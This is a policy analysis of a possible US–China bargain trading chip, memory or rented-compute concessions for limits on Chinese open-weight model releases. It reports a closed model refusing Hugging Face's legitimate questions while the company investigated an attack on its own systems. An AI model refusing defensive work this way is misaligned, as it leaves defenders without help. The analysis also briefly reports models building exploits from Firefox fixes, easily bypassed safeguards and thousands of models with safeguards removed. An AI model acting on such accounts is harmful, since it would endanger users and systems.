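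Security fixes can take days or weeks to reach users, and they can help attackers in the meantime. The Firefox browser's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. As open models improve, the delay becomes more dangerous.

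The first six months of a delay would therefore most help organisations that update their systems promptly, such as software companies and large banks. The next six months would matter more to slower organisations such as hospitals, which may have to test an update on old equipment or wait for a supplier. Some machines never get updates, so a delay would only postpone the danger to them.

If the delay applied to every strong model, attackers' free tools would stay six months or a year older than otherwise. This would help even though programmers keep writing software with new flaws, because defenders could check that software with better models than the attackers had.

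Washington would gain much less from a very short delay. Z.ai used the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights to test its safeguards and give selected security partners controlled access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards were still easy to get around, and two weeks is too short for most organisations to find and fix serious flaws in their systems.

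Biological weapons are a harder case because a twelve-month delay would cover only part of the time needed to prepare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to prepare even if the work went well. The delay would still be worth having, since the harm could be enormous and governments could use the year to stockpile equipment or tighten checks on laboratories that sell DNA.

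The risk of biological weapons may be Washington's best reason for wanting restraint, but there is much less public evidence about it than about hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but this tested the model's safeguards, not whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon. The British institute warns that its hacking results don't carry over to other abilities.

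### The industry letter and the case for defenders

After K3's release in July, American officials discussed banning Chinese open models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories came to include Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The letter doesn't mention China, but if its argument is right, Washington would lose something by bargaining for fewer open models.

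The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. When many teams can examine a model, more will find its weaknesses and build safeguards. A few closed models would be single points of failure, since thieves can steal them and outsiders can't see when they go wrong.

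Hugging Face's experience that month supports the point about access. When it tried to investigate the attack on its systems, an American closed model misclassified its questions as attempted hacking and refused to help, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Hugging Face therefore used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted advanced defensive tools to reach small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software, not only the users a few closed developers select.

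Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He agreed that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, widening access and giving customers more control. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, gave biology as his main example, and proposed settling the question by testing each model before release.

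On biology Amodei has the better argument, since a vaccine maker gains far less from an open model than an attacker might.

In computer security, the balance probably depends on who gets access first. The Firefox study shows how attackers can benefit from a model that everyone receives at once. Hugging Face's experience shows that closed models can refuse careful defenders' requests when they most need help. But a programme that verified defenders and relaxed the safeguards for them could have given Hugging Face a model that would answer. Such a programme would also give defenders a head start, which an open release does not. However, someone would have to choose who gets in, and a small hospital in Brazil is unlikely to be among the first admitted.

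If China held back its strongest models, Washington would get more protection from the delay by also persuading American developers to give more defenders, including foreign ones, access to their models.

### Less competition for American companies

Chinese open models hold down the price of AI. In the British institute's July tests, on tasks that both models could reliably solve, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.28. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

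Anthropic and OpenAI would probably gain the most if the Chinese releases stopped. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI signed the letter. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

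The letter's supporters have interests too. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and that companies such as Replit, a coding platform, build products on other firms' models. Replit's president told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought everyone in the business would welcome.

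Less competition would mostly move money from American businesses that use AI to American developers, so the country as a whole would gain little. Cheap hosted access to Chinese models would remain, so ending the releases would mainly affect companies that run a Chinese model on American machines to protect their data, a precaution Washington has little reason to discourage.

Officials who worry about dependence on China would still see a benefit. A report of 20 November by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China compares the models with Huawei's cheap telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen warn that American firms could come to rely on Chinese models and then face higher fees or lose access to the newest versions.

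A deal to limit releases would cause the loss of access that the chairmen fear, and Washington would have to make concessions to get it. The deal might still make sense, because companies would have notice and could switch to American models. But protecting American users of Chinese AI is a different goal from reducing Chinese releases, even when supporters of both cite national security.

### A slower China, and Amodei's objection

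Stopping the releases could slow Chinese AI a little, because developers would learn less from one another's weights unless Beijing arranged private sharing. But a promise to stop releases would not keep them from training stronger models.

In his statement, Amodei says his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. It doesn't matter to him whether such a model has open weights. The most dangerous one might be "trained in secret and handed only to the People’s Liberation Army" and China's security services. He ranks misuse by criminals and terrorists second.

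Amodei therefore opposes selling China powerful chips or the machinery to make them. China can make only limited numbers of advanced chips, so he believes it cannot overtake the United States without American ones. Chip controls also help against misuse, because a developer with fewer chips will publish weaker models. Amodei wrote about bans, not about a trade, but his reasoning counts strongly against offering chips in return for an end to the releases. Washington would be reducing the risk of misuse by adding to the danger he considers worse, that China overtakes the United States.

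Amodei's ranking of the two dangers doesn't settle whether Washington should make a deal, because that also depends on how much the deal would change each one. A small supply of second-tier chips might barely affect the military balance, while a firm limit on releases could spare thousands of organisations from attack. A large supply of the best chips would be much harder to justify. His argument is therefore best read as a case for limiting how many chips Washington offers and how advanced they are.

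Others doubt that chip controls can achieve what he hopes. Elly Rostoum, in an article for the think tank CEPA, argues that they give American companies a handful of years before China makes its own advanced chips. She would use that time to build more computing power in the United States and agree with China on testing standards, red lines and crisis hotlines. But she also thinks that compute will very likely decide the AI race, and that Huawei can still make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can. If she is right, the United States would lose the most by giving up its chip advantage in the next few years.

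Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, since chip controls weaken its Chinese rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Commercial interest may explain Anthropic's views, but it isn't evidence that a secret military model would be less dangerous.

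Amodei does want China to cooperate on testing models before release, which he writes would work only if it were global. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it serves China's interest too. If he is right, Washington could get some of the restraint it most wants without offering chips.

Washington would also know less about China's progress if there were fewer open releases. Published weights let American and British officials examine China's best models in detail on their own machines. The joint assessment of K3 covered only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and the British institute planned to run its standard tests once the weights came out. If developers kept their best models private, the secret model that Amodei fears would be a little easier to hide.

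### What would still be available

GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro will remain available to attackers whatever China promises, and attackers will probably get more out of them over time by giving them better tools and instructions. The British institute noted that its tests likely understated what open models could do, because it hadn't tried to get the best performance from them. Washington would be making concessions to stop further increases in capability from this level.

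In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen, citing public reports, write that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Since that model already existed, a later promise about new releases couldn't have prevented the attack. The case shows how much damage criminals can do without the latest model, and so how long the open models already released will remain useful to them.

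Developers outside China could also release models to replace the Chinese ones. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia publish weights, as do the American startups Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Mistral in France. If one of them released a model as capable as the one a Chinese company withheld, Washington would have gained nothing from its concession.

For now, American open models are weak substitutes for the best Chinese ones. In May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's scale of overall ability. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8, close to the scores of closed American models from early 2025. If gpt-oss-120b had been the best open model that May, open models would have trailed the frontier by well over a year instead of four months. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is uncertain, and American developers have published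 newer models since. But GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was still the most capable open model for hacking from any country when CAISI assessed it in September.

For now, then, Chinese restraint would substantially limit what attackers can download. How long this lasts depends partly on Washington. The House chairmen found that the United States lacks an open model that can compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and they want it to build one. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, likewise suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The more successful an American open model was, the less Chinese restraint would protect anyone, unless the American model faced the same limit. A reported plan would link the two countries' limits by capping American open models at the level of the best Chinese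 ones.

### What Washington can do alone

The United States can keep Chinese models out of its own government without Beijing's agreement. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying them, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. Washington has since ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

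After K3 came out, officials considered broader measures, including declaring a national emergency so that the president could restrict dealings in Chinese models, requiring companies to disclose their use of the models, and having intelligence agencies and financial regulators issue warnings. Axios reported that the administration had also weighed sanctions on laboratories accused of distilling American models. According to a New York Times account relayed by The Decoder, the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all Chinese models.

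A targeted ban is the more sensible choice, because it could cover models that are good at hacking and leave alone the small ones that inspect factory parts or answer customers. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes a similarly selective rule for both American and foreign models. Every sufficiently capable model would have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could offer it in the United States. Chinese developers who wanted American customers would then have a reason to make safer models.

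In a seven-month investigation, the House chairmen questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They want the government to find out where Chinese models are running, share information about threats, strengthen defences, punish illicit distillation and work with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, a 2026 article on the news site The Record, reports that the chairmen would also bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

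Even these limited rules would be hard to enforce. Anyone can download a model, retrain it, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning where it came from. A hospital might buy scheduling software and never learn that it contains Qwen.

Such rules can protect American data and reduce American dependence on China, but they do very little to stop criminals. As Amodei put it, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A gang in another country can download GLM-5.3 from a site outside American jurisdiction, run it on its own machines and attack a bank in Ohio without dealing with any company that follows American law. A ban could leave the bank worse off if its security team had been using the same model to look for weaknesses.

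American restrictions might still affect releases indirectly. A ban would deprive Moonshot of the fees it wants from American cloud companies and some of the publicity that comes with American users, which might give it less reason to publish. But Moonshot could also publish under looser terms to win customers elsewhere, and DeepSeek has no such fees to lose.

Washington can do more about misuse abroad by helping defenders at home and in allied countries repair their systems sooner. It can also try to make Chinese models weaker. Amodei thinks a crackdown on large-scale distillation would help, because copying from American models brings Chinese ones to within a few months of the frontier, but how much it would help is uncertain. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make K3. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the timing made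 any significant effect unlikely. Chip controls are therefore the strongest tool the United States has for slowing the progress of models it cannot stop China from publishing, and a trade would require it to loosen them.

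## What computing power could Washington offer, and does Beijing want it?

Washington could offer older or newer AI chips, memory chips, chipmaking equipment, or rented compute in data centres abroad. The main chip it has offered so far is Nvidia's H200. More H200 licences would probably win little restraint, because Beijing has let in only a fraction of the chips Washington approved, though Chinese companies want many more. Beijing would probably value memory and equipment more, since they help China make its own chips, but Washington is least willing to offer them. Rented compute may be the most practical offer, because Washington restricted it only in November 2026 and easing that rule would send no hardware to China.

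### The possible concessions

| Concession | What China would gain | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older AI chips, such as the H20 and H200 | More compute within months | Licences, case by case |
| Newer AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series | More compute per chip | No sales |
| High-bandwidth memory | A part that Chinese AI chips need | Export controls |
| Chipmaking equipment | The ability to make more and better chips for years | Bans on some machines for everyone, and on others for certain companies |
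| Rented compute abroad | Use of American chips without importing them | Licences above a size threshold |

Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024. The chip is old by American standards, but *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, found it about 30 percent more powerful than the best Chinese chip at the time, Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027.

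Prices on China's unofficial market show that buyers would pay much more for newer chips. At the end of October, sellers there were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s and over 20 million yuan for one with Blackwell chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Blackwell licences would be valuable to China but very hard to get approved in Washington. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale". Amodei also opposes chip sales, and his company Anthropic has argued that tighter controls could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months.

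### Selling chips for cash

The Trump administration has allowed two rounds of chip sales to China, and both times it asked for money. The first round was for the H20, which Nvidia designed in late 2023 to comply with US limits. The chip is slow at training large models but has enough fast memory to run them well. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

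On 8 December 2025, Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to China in return for a 25 percent share for the US government. The detailed terms came in January, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis by Wang and Delach for Georgetown University. An outside laboratory must test the chips, and sales to China cannot exceed half the number sold to American customers. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from a factory in Taiwan, before they go on to China.

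Companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. The figures come from licence records released in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000 and Baidu's 43,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent.

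The official in charge of the licences pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Washington can therefore demand less in return for the chips, because Beijing could reasonably ask why it should limit open releases to get something its companies were recently allowed to buy for cash.

### Why the chips stayed in Hong Kong

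Most of the approved chips have not reached mainland China. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was granting import licences case by case and that each company had to keep most of its chips outside the mainland. Many of the chips went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

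By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October but planned no more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that its chair spoke of "national security dynamics" changing the market.

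The sales figure gives a rough check on the deliveries. A year earlier, an eight-chip server cost just under $40,000 per chip, about a third of the October price. At that earlier price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 60,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each. That is far fewer than the 600,000 chips the two people estimated were in Hong Kong, so either Nvidia had not yet sold most of them or the estimate was too high.

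Chinese companies want more chips. The unofficial price of an H200 server tripled in a year, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for more than $35 billion. Those cards are weaker than the H200, but US rules allow their sale. China can therefore add a lot of computing power without any concession from Washington, so another weak chip like the H20 would be a poor offer.

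The limit on H200s comes from Beijing. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for running models. Beijing's position has changed over the year, since it had earlier authorised 400,000 for three companies, according to Wang and Delach. Both figures are well below what Washington approved.

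A licence for another million H200s would therefore mostly add to the stockpile in Hong Kong, and Washington cannot get restraint on open-weight releases in exchange for chips that Beijing declines. Beijing might be refusing partly to get better terms, since it has never banned the chip outright. But it is also spending heavily to replace Nvidia, with subsidies of as much as $70 billion for its chipmakers, which suggests the refusal is more than a bargaining tactic.

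### How many chips would change the balance

Phillips-Robins argues that the number of chips sold matters much more than the decision to sell. He estimated that the US had more than ten times as much installed AI compute as China. If China bought over 2 million H200s in a year, the US would have only 1.2 to 5 times as much. Sales of a couple of hundred thousand would leave the US lead large, and many of those chips would only replace ones that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled in or rented.

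The forecast of 2 million came from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and assumed no limit on exports. In its own study, IFP counted only the compute produced in 2026, not the installed total. It expected the United States to have 21 to 49 times as much of that compute as China with no exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales.

These ranges are wide because nobody knew how many chips Chinese companies would buy, and because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Blackwell chips can use 4-bit numbers but H200s cannot, so the US lead is 49 times if developers can do most of their work in 4 bits, and 21 times if they need 8.

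Newer figures make a rough update possible. In January 2026 IFP estimated that the new rule could allow up to a million chips, or about four times the compute China could manufacture itself that year. This puts China's own production at the equivalent of 250,000 H200s. Setting American production at 21 or 49 times that amount, and adding imports to China's side, gives the following leads in 2026 production:

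| H200s reaching China | US lead if work needs 8 bits | US lead if 4 bits are enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 times | 49 times |
| 60,000 (rough deliveries, August to October) | 17 times | 40 times |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported ceiling in July) | 12 times | 27 times |
| 879,000 (US approvals to May) | 5 times | 11 times |
| 2 million (the Carnegie case) | 2.3 times | 5.4 times |

The table leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and everything made before 2026, and it treats all the approved chips as H200s. Its starting point looks reasonable. Even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026, a very generous assumption, they would have only 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output, a 25-fold lead for Nvidia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

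Washington approved enough chip exports to China to cut the US lead in new compute by more than three-quarters, and got no promise about AI models in return. Beijing let in so few of the chips that the lead barely changed. If Beijing limited imports to 200,000 chips, Washington would be taking a moderate risk but offering only a moderate incentive. Many in Washington could not accept an offer large enough to change China's position.

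### The Chinese debate over American chips

Wang and Delach reviewed what Chinese state media and writers close to policy said about buying the H200. The argument for buying rests on China's shortage of compute. The business newspaper Securities Times reported that chips like the H200 were still better suited to heavy training work.

Much of the most authoritative commentary is sceptical, mainly because Washington can cut off the supply. Chinese companies had built systems around the H20 when the Trump administration stopped sales without warning in April 2025. The state newspaper Economic Daily argued that temporarily loosening the restrictions could not restore trust. This objection would be even stronger for a deal that traded chips for restraint in releasing models. To enforce such a deal, Washington would want to be able to stop deliveries if a Chinese company published a forbidden model,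 and that threat would make it harder for companies to plan around the chips.

Another worry is that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers just when they need sales and experience. Caixin's *Beijing’s H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) made this point about Cambricon and Moore Threads, two smaller chip designers. The worry is weaker during a shortage, since a company that can't get enough chips may buy everything Huawei can make and still want H200s. Beijing's reported plan from July also makes room for both, with American chips for training and Chinese ones for running models.

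The shortage does less to answer the objection about software. Developers program Nvidia chips with the company's CUDA tools, and moving that work to Huawei's system is slow and costly. People's Daily warned in 2025 that Nvidia used CUDA to lock customers in. American officials have said much the same. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis from July 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as wanting Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American AI stack". Washington can't expect Beijing to make extra concessions for a product that American officials say is meant to create dependence.

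Chinese officials also raised security concerns. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that could let outsiders track chips or shut them down. Nvidia denied having any. The concern is serious for military and government systems but matters less for a startup training a model it plans to publish anyway.

Rhodium Group gives another reason for Beijing to wait. The administration justified selling the H20 by arguing that American chips should compete wherever Huawei had a similar product. By that logic, whenever Huawei's chips improve, Washington has a reason to allow sales of better American ones. China can then get the better American chips by investing in Huawei, which it wants to do anyway, without promising anything about open models.

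### Memory and chipmaking equipment

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed beside an AI processor to supply it with data. Without enough of it, the processor spends much of its time waiting. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, calls this memory the main constraint on running AI models and puts China one generation behind. The Chinese company CXMT is shipping memory in 2026 equivalent to what the South Korean company SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024.

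Huawei could put imported memory into its own processors, so this offer would avoid the objection that foreign chips take Huawei's customers. Chinese developers could also still use Huawei's software. Beijing would depend on a supply that Washington could cut off, but only until CXMT caught up, which Futurum expects in 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is right, the offer will lose much of its value within a year or two.

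Chipmaking equipment would be worth more to China than chips, and for longer. Each machine can make chips for years, and Washington would have no say over who used those chips. Immersion lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, print the fine patterns on advanced chips. When Phillips-Robins wrote in December 2025, only some Chinese companies were barred from buying them, and the House committee on China wanted to extend the ban to all Chinese companies. He called the machines a key choke point and favoured tighter limits.

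Rhodium Group calls the equipment controls "foundational", meaning they are supposed to hold back China's chip industry permanently. It contrasts them with "transactional" controls, which Washington imposes or lifts in order to bargain. It expected the administration to keep the equipment controls even while selling more chips. The argument for selling Nvidia's chips depends on keeping those controls, since the sales are meant to keep China buying American products instead of making its own.

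Washington would therefore lose the most from the concessions that best fit Beijing's plans. It might be able to offer smaller versions, such as licensing a fixed amount of memory, which would allow Huawei to make a roughly predictable number of extra processors. It could also promise not to extend the lithography ban to more companies, or leave engineers free to service machines already in China. The Dutch government would have to agree to the offers involving ASML, and it might resent being asked to change its rules for an American bargain.

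### Rented compute and the November rule

Nobody knows how much American compute Chinese companies rent in countries such as Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and calculates at about the same speed. Even the lowest estimate is around ten times the number of H200s that Nvidia seems to have delivered by October.

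The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. The department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of compute (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

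The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. That is enough to run about 16 full-precision copies of Qwen3.8-Max but far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its work among them.

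Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media are exempt.

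Washington has restricted Chinese access to rented compute, so it could now offer to restore some of that access. It could license certain data centres to serve certain Chinese customers, or raise the threshold at which the restrictions apply. Either offer would suit both governments better than the sale of more H200s to China. Beijing would not have to approve any imports, and foreign chips would not fill Chinese data centres that Huawei hopes to supply. Washington would benefit because the hardware would stay abroad, where the operator could cut off a customer.

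Rented compute could also help the companies that would lose most from withholding their model weights. With enough rented chips in Singapore, Moonshot could keep a model's weights private and sell foreign users hosted access to it, without building a data centre. H200 chips exported to China, by contrast, would probably go to Alibaba or Tencent.

Rented compute would leave Chinese companies dependent on Washington, and some customers would refuse to send data to a Chinese company wherever its servers were. Not every startup would want to build its business on access that would end if a rival published a forbidden model. But Chinese companies rented this capacity before November with little apparent objection from Beijing. That is better evidence of demand than the record of the H200.

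Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although a Commerce Department bureau normally writes export rules. The rule may therefore be partly a bargaining tool. No official has said so, and the rule's supporters in Congress would resist trading it away.

### The rare-earth exchange of 2025

The two governments have traded technology controls before. In April 2025, during a tariff fight, Washington restricted the H20 and China put export controls on seven rare earths. China then held back licences for rare earths and the magnets made from them, and factories around the world faced shutdowns. Washington looked for something to bargain with and, according to Rhodium Group, imposed controls on chip-design software, then withdrew them as the two sides reached a truce. In July it let H20 sales resume.

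US officials publicly disagreed about whether the H20 was part of the bargain. Lutnick suggested that Washington had reversed the ban in return for rare-earth magnets. Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". The controls on design software are a clearer case, because Washington openly used them as leverage. Together, the two episodes show that Washington will relax some technology controls in exchange for something it badly needs from China.

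The H200 approval is weaker evidence. Caixin's commentary called it a continuation of the "rare earths for chips" exchange and a diplomatic victory for China. Phillips-Robins points out that Trump had already won a trade truce in October without offering chips, then approved the H200 six weeks later and got nothing visible in return. Both descriptions could be partly true if Trump approved the chip in exchange for good relations in general, but such an exchange would not commit China to anything in particular.

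The comparison with open models fails partly because Washington gave up very little in 2025. It had imposed the software and H20 controls only weeks or months earlier, so lifting them mostly returned Chinese companies to where they had been in March. Allowing exports of memory, equipment or Blackwell chips would be a new concession that loosened controls Washington has built up since 2022. Only the rule on rented compute resembles the controls lifted in 2025, because that rule is recent and Washington could ease it without touching the older ones.

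Second, a shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, and its owner will complain to the White House at once. The harm from open models is spread across many victims and is harder to trace to a particular release, so Washington has felt less pressure to offer concessions to reduce it. A deal would also cost China more than in 2025. Its mining companies earned money when rare earth exports resumed, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai would lose customers for as long as they kept their best models private.

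## Could anyone check that China was holding back?

Outsiders could easily check whether a named Chinese company had published its weights, because they would see the files within hours. Measuring a published model's capabilities takes days or weeks. Outsiders might never discover a private transfer to a friendly government, and Beijing could describe a deliberate leak as a theft. Even easy detection usually comes too late, because other people have already copied the weights.

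### What published weights let outsiders check

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for US–China cooperation. Their reason is that researchers in any country can download an open-weight model and test whether it meets an agreed standard, whereas with a closed model they would have to trust the developer or build special equipment to monitor it.

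Both countries already test open models. CAISI has compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has checked 15 leading coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose a joint technical working group to build on these tests. Policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers, would meet regularly to share their main concerns and best practices. If the meetings went well, the group could help write shared standards for high-risk open models and later discuss red lines for closed models.

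Open-source AI may already have been on the leaders' agenda for the May summit. Loke and Casper cite US media reports that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three planned AI topics, though neither government confirmed this. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing a month later, want to keep open-source policy out of the talks. Neither pair wants a trade, and Loke and Casper warn both sides against turning AI governance into "geopolitical tit-for-tat".

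Their point about checking applies to standards that a published model must meet, such as refusing to help with weapons. A promise to hold back releases mostly concerns models that outsiders cannot download. If Alibaba promised to keep Qwen4-Max private, anyone could confirm that the weights were missing from public sites. But as long as Alibaba kept that promise, nobody outside could inspect the weights, count the copies or find out who held one.

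A deal could contain any of five promises, and the evidence for each is very different.

| Promise | Evidence | Who would see it first | How fast | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named company publishes no weights | Files on download sites | Anyone | Hours | New weights under the company's name |
| Nobody publishes a model above a threshold | Tests of the model | Government testers and security firms | Days to weeks | High scores for a model already in circulation |
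| No private transfers to favoured states or companies | Contracts, network records, informants | The parties, perhaps intelligence agencies | Months, years or never | A foreign ministry running a model it could not have downloaded |
| No leaks | The leaked files and the developer's security logs | Whoever finds the upload, but only the developer has the logs | Hours for the leak, much longer for its cause | An anonymous upload |
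| Tests before release | Dated reports and a record of the files tested | The developer and its regulator | At once with inspectors, otherwise after release | A missing report, or a different model from the one tested |

### Public releases, subsidiaries and derivatives

A promise by Moonshot to publish no more weights would be easy to monitor. A program could check Moonshot's pages on Hugging Face and ModelScope every few minutes. The company would have little reason to hide a release, since it publishes models partly for attention.

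It is harder to say which companies the promise covers. Moonshot could train a model in Singapore on rented chips and let a local subsidiary publish it. China's draft export rules might not apply to weights that had never been in China. A deal could cover any company under Chinese control, and ownership records would usually show which companies those were. But a startup that moved to Singapore, as Manus did, and also changed owners could fairly claim that it was no longer Chinese.

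Other companies also build new models from Chinese weights. The American legal technology company Harvey based its model Tenet on Kimi K3, Xinhua reported in September. Some derivatives are more worrying because someone has removed their safeguards. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating such removal, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). China cannot promise to stop people from modifying weights they already have, so a deal would need to exempt derivatives of older models. Moonshot could exploit that exemption by giving a new model to a foreign partner, which would publish it as its own improved version of K3.

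If the promise covered only models above a capability threshold, someone would have to test each model to know whether its release broke the promise. British and American testers finished just in time for Kimi K3, but the British results for K3.1 Pro came about a month after its weights were released. If that model had exceeded an agreed limit, criminals could have downloaded it weeks before the testers proved the breach.

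### Private transfers and leaks

China could keep every strong model off public sites and still give the weights to a friendly government or company. At half a byte per parameter, Qwen4-Max would take up 1.2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The recipient wouldn't need a large data centre, since Qwen3.8-Max, which is the same size, runs on 48 H200 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, relies on a single study to show that observers can detect hidden facilities with the power of about 10,000 H100 chips, which is about 200 times what the recipient would need to run the model.

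Most research on verification deals with a different problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what a country does with thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that most such methods need years of development.

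Copying a file uses almost no computing power, so the technical methods would reveal little about a private transfer even once they were ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more relevant method, which is to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. In principle, the record might show a file the size of a model going out, but a developer could keep another copy of the weights on ordinary storage that nobody was monitoring.

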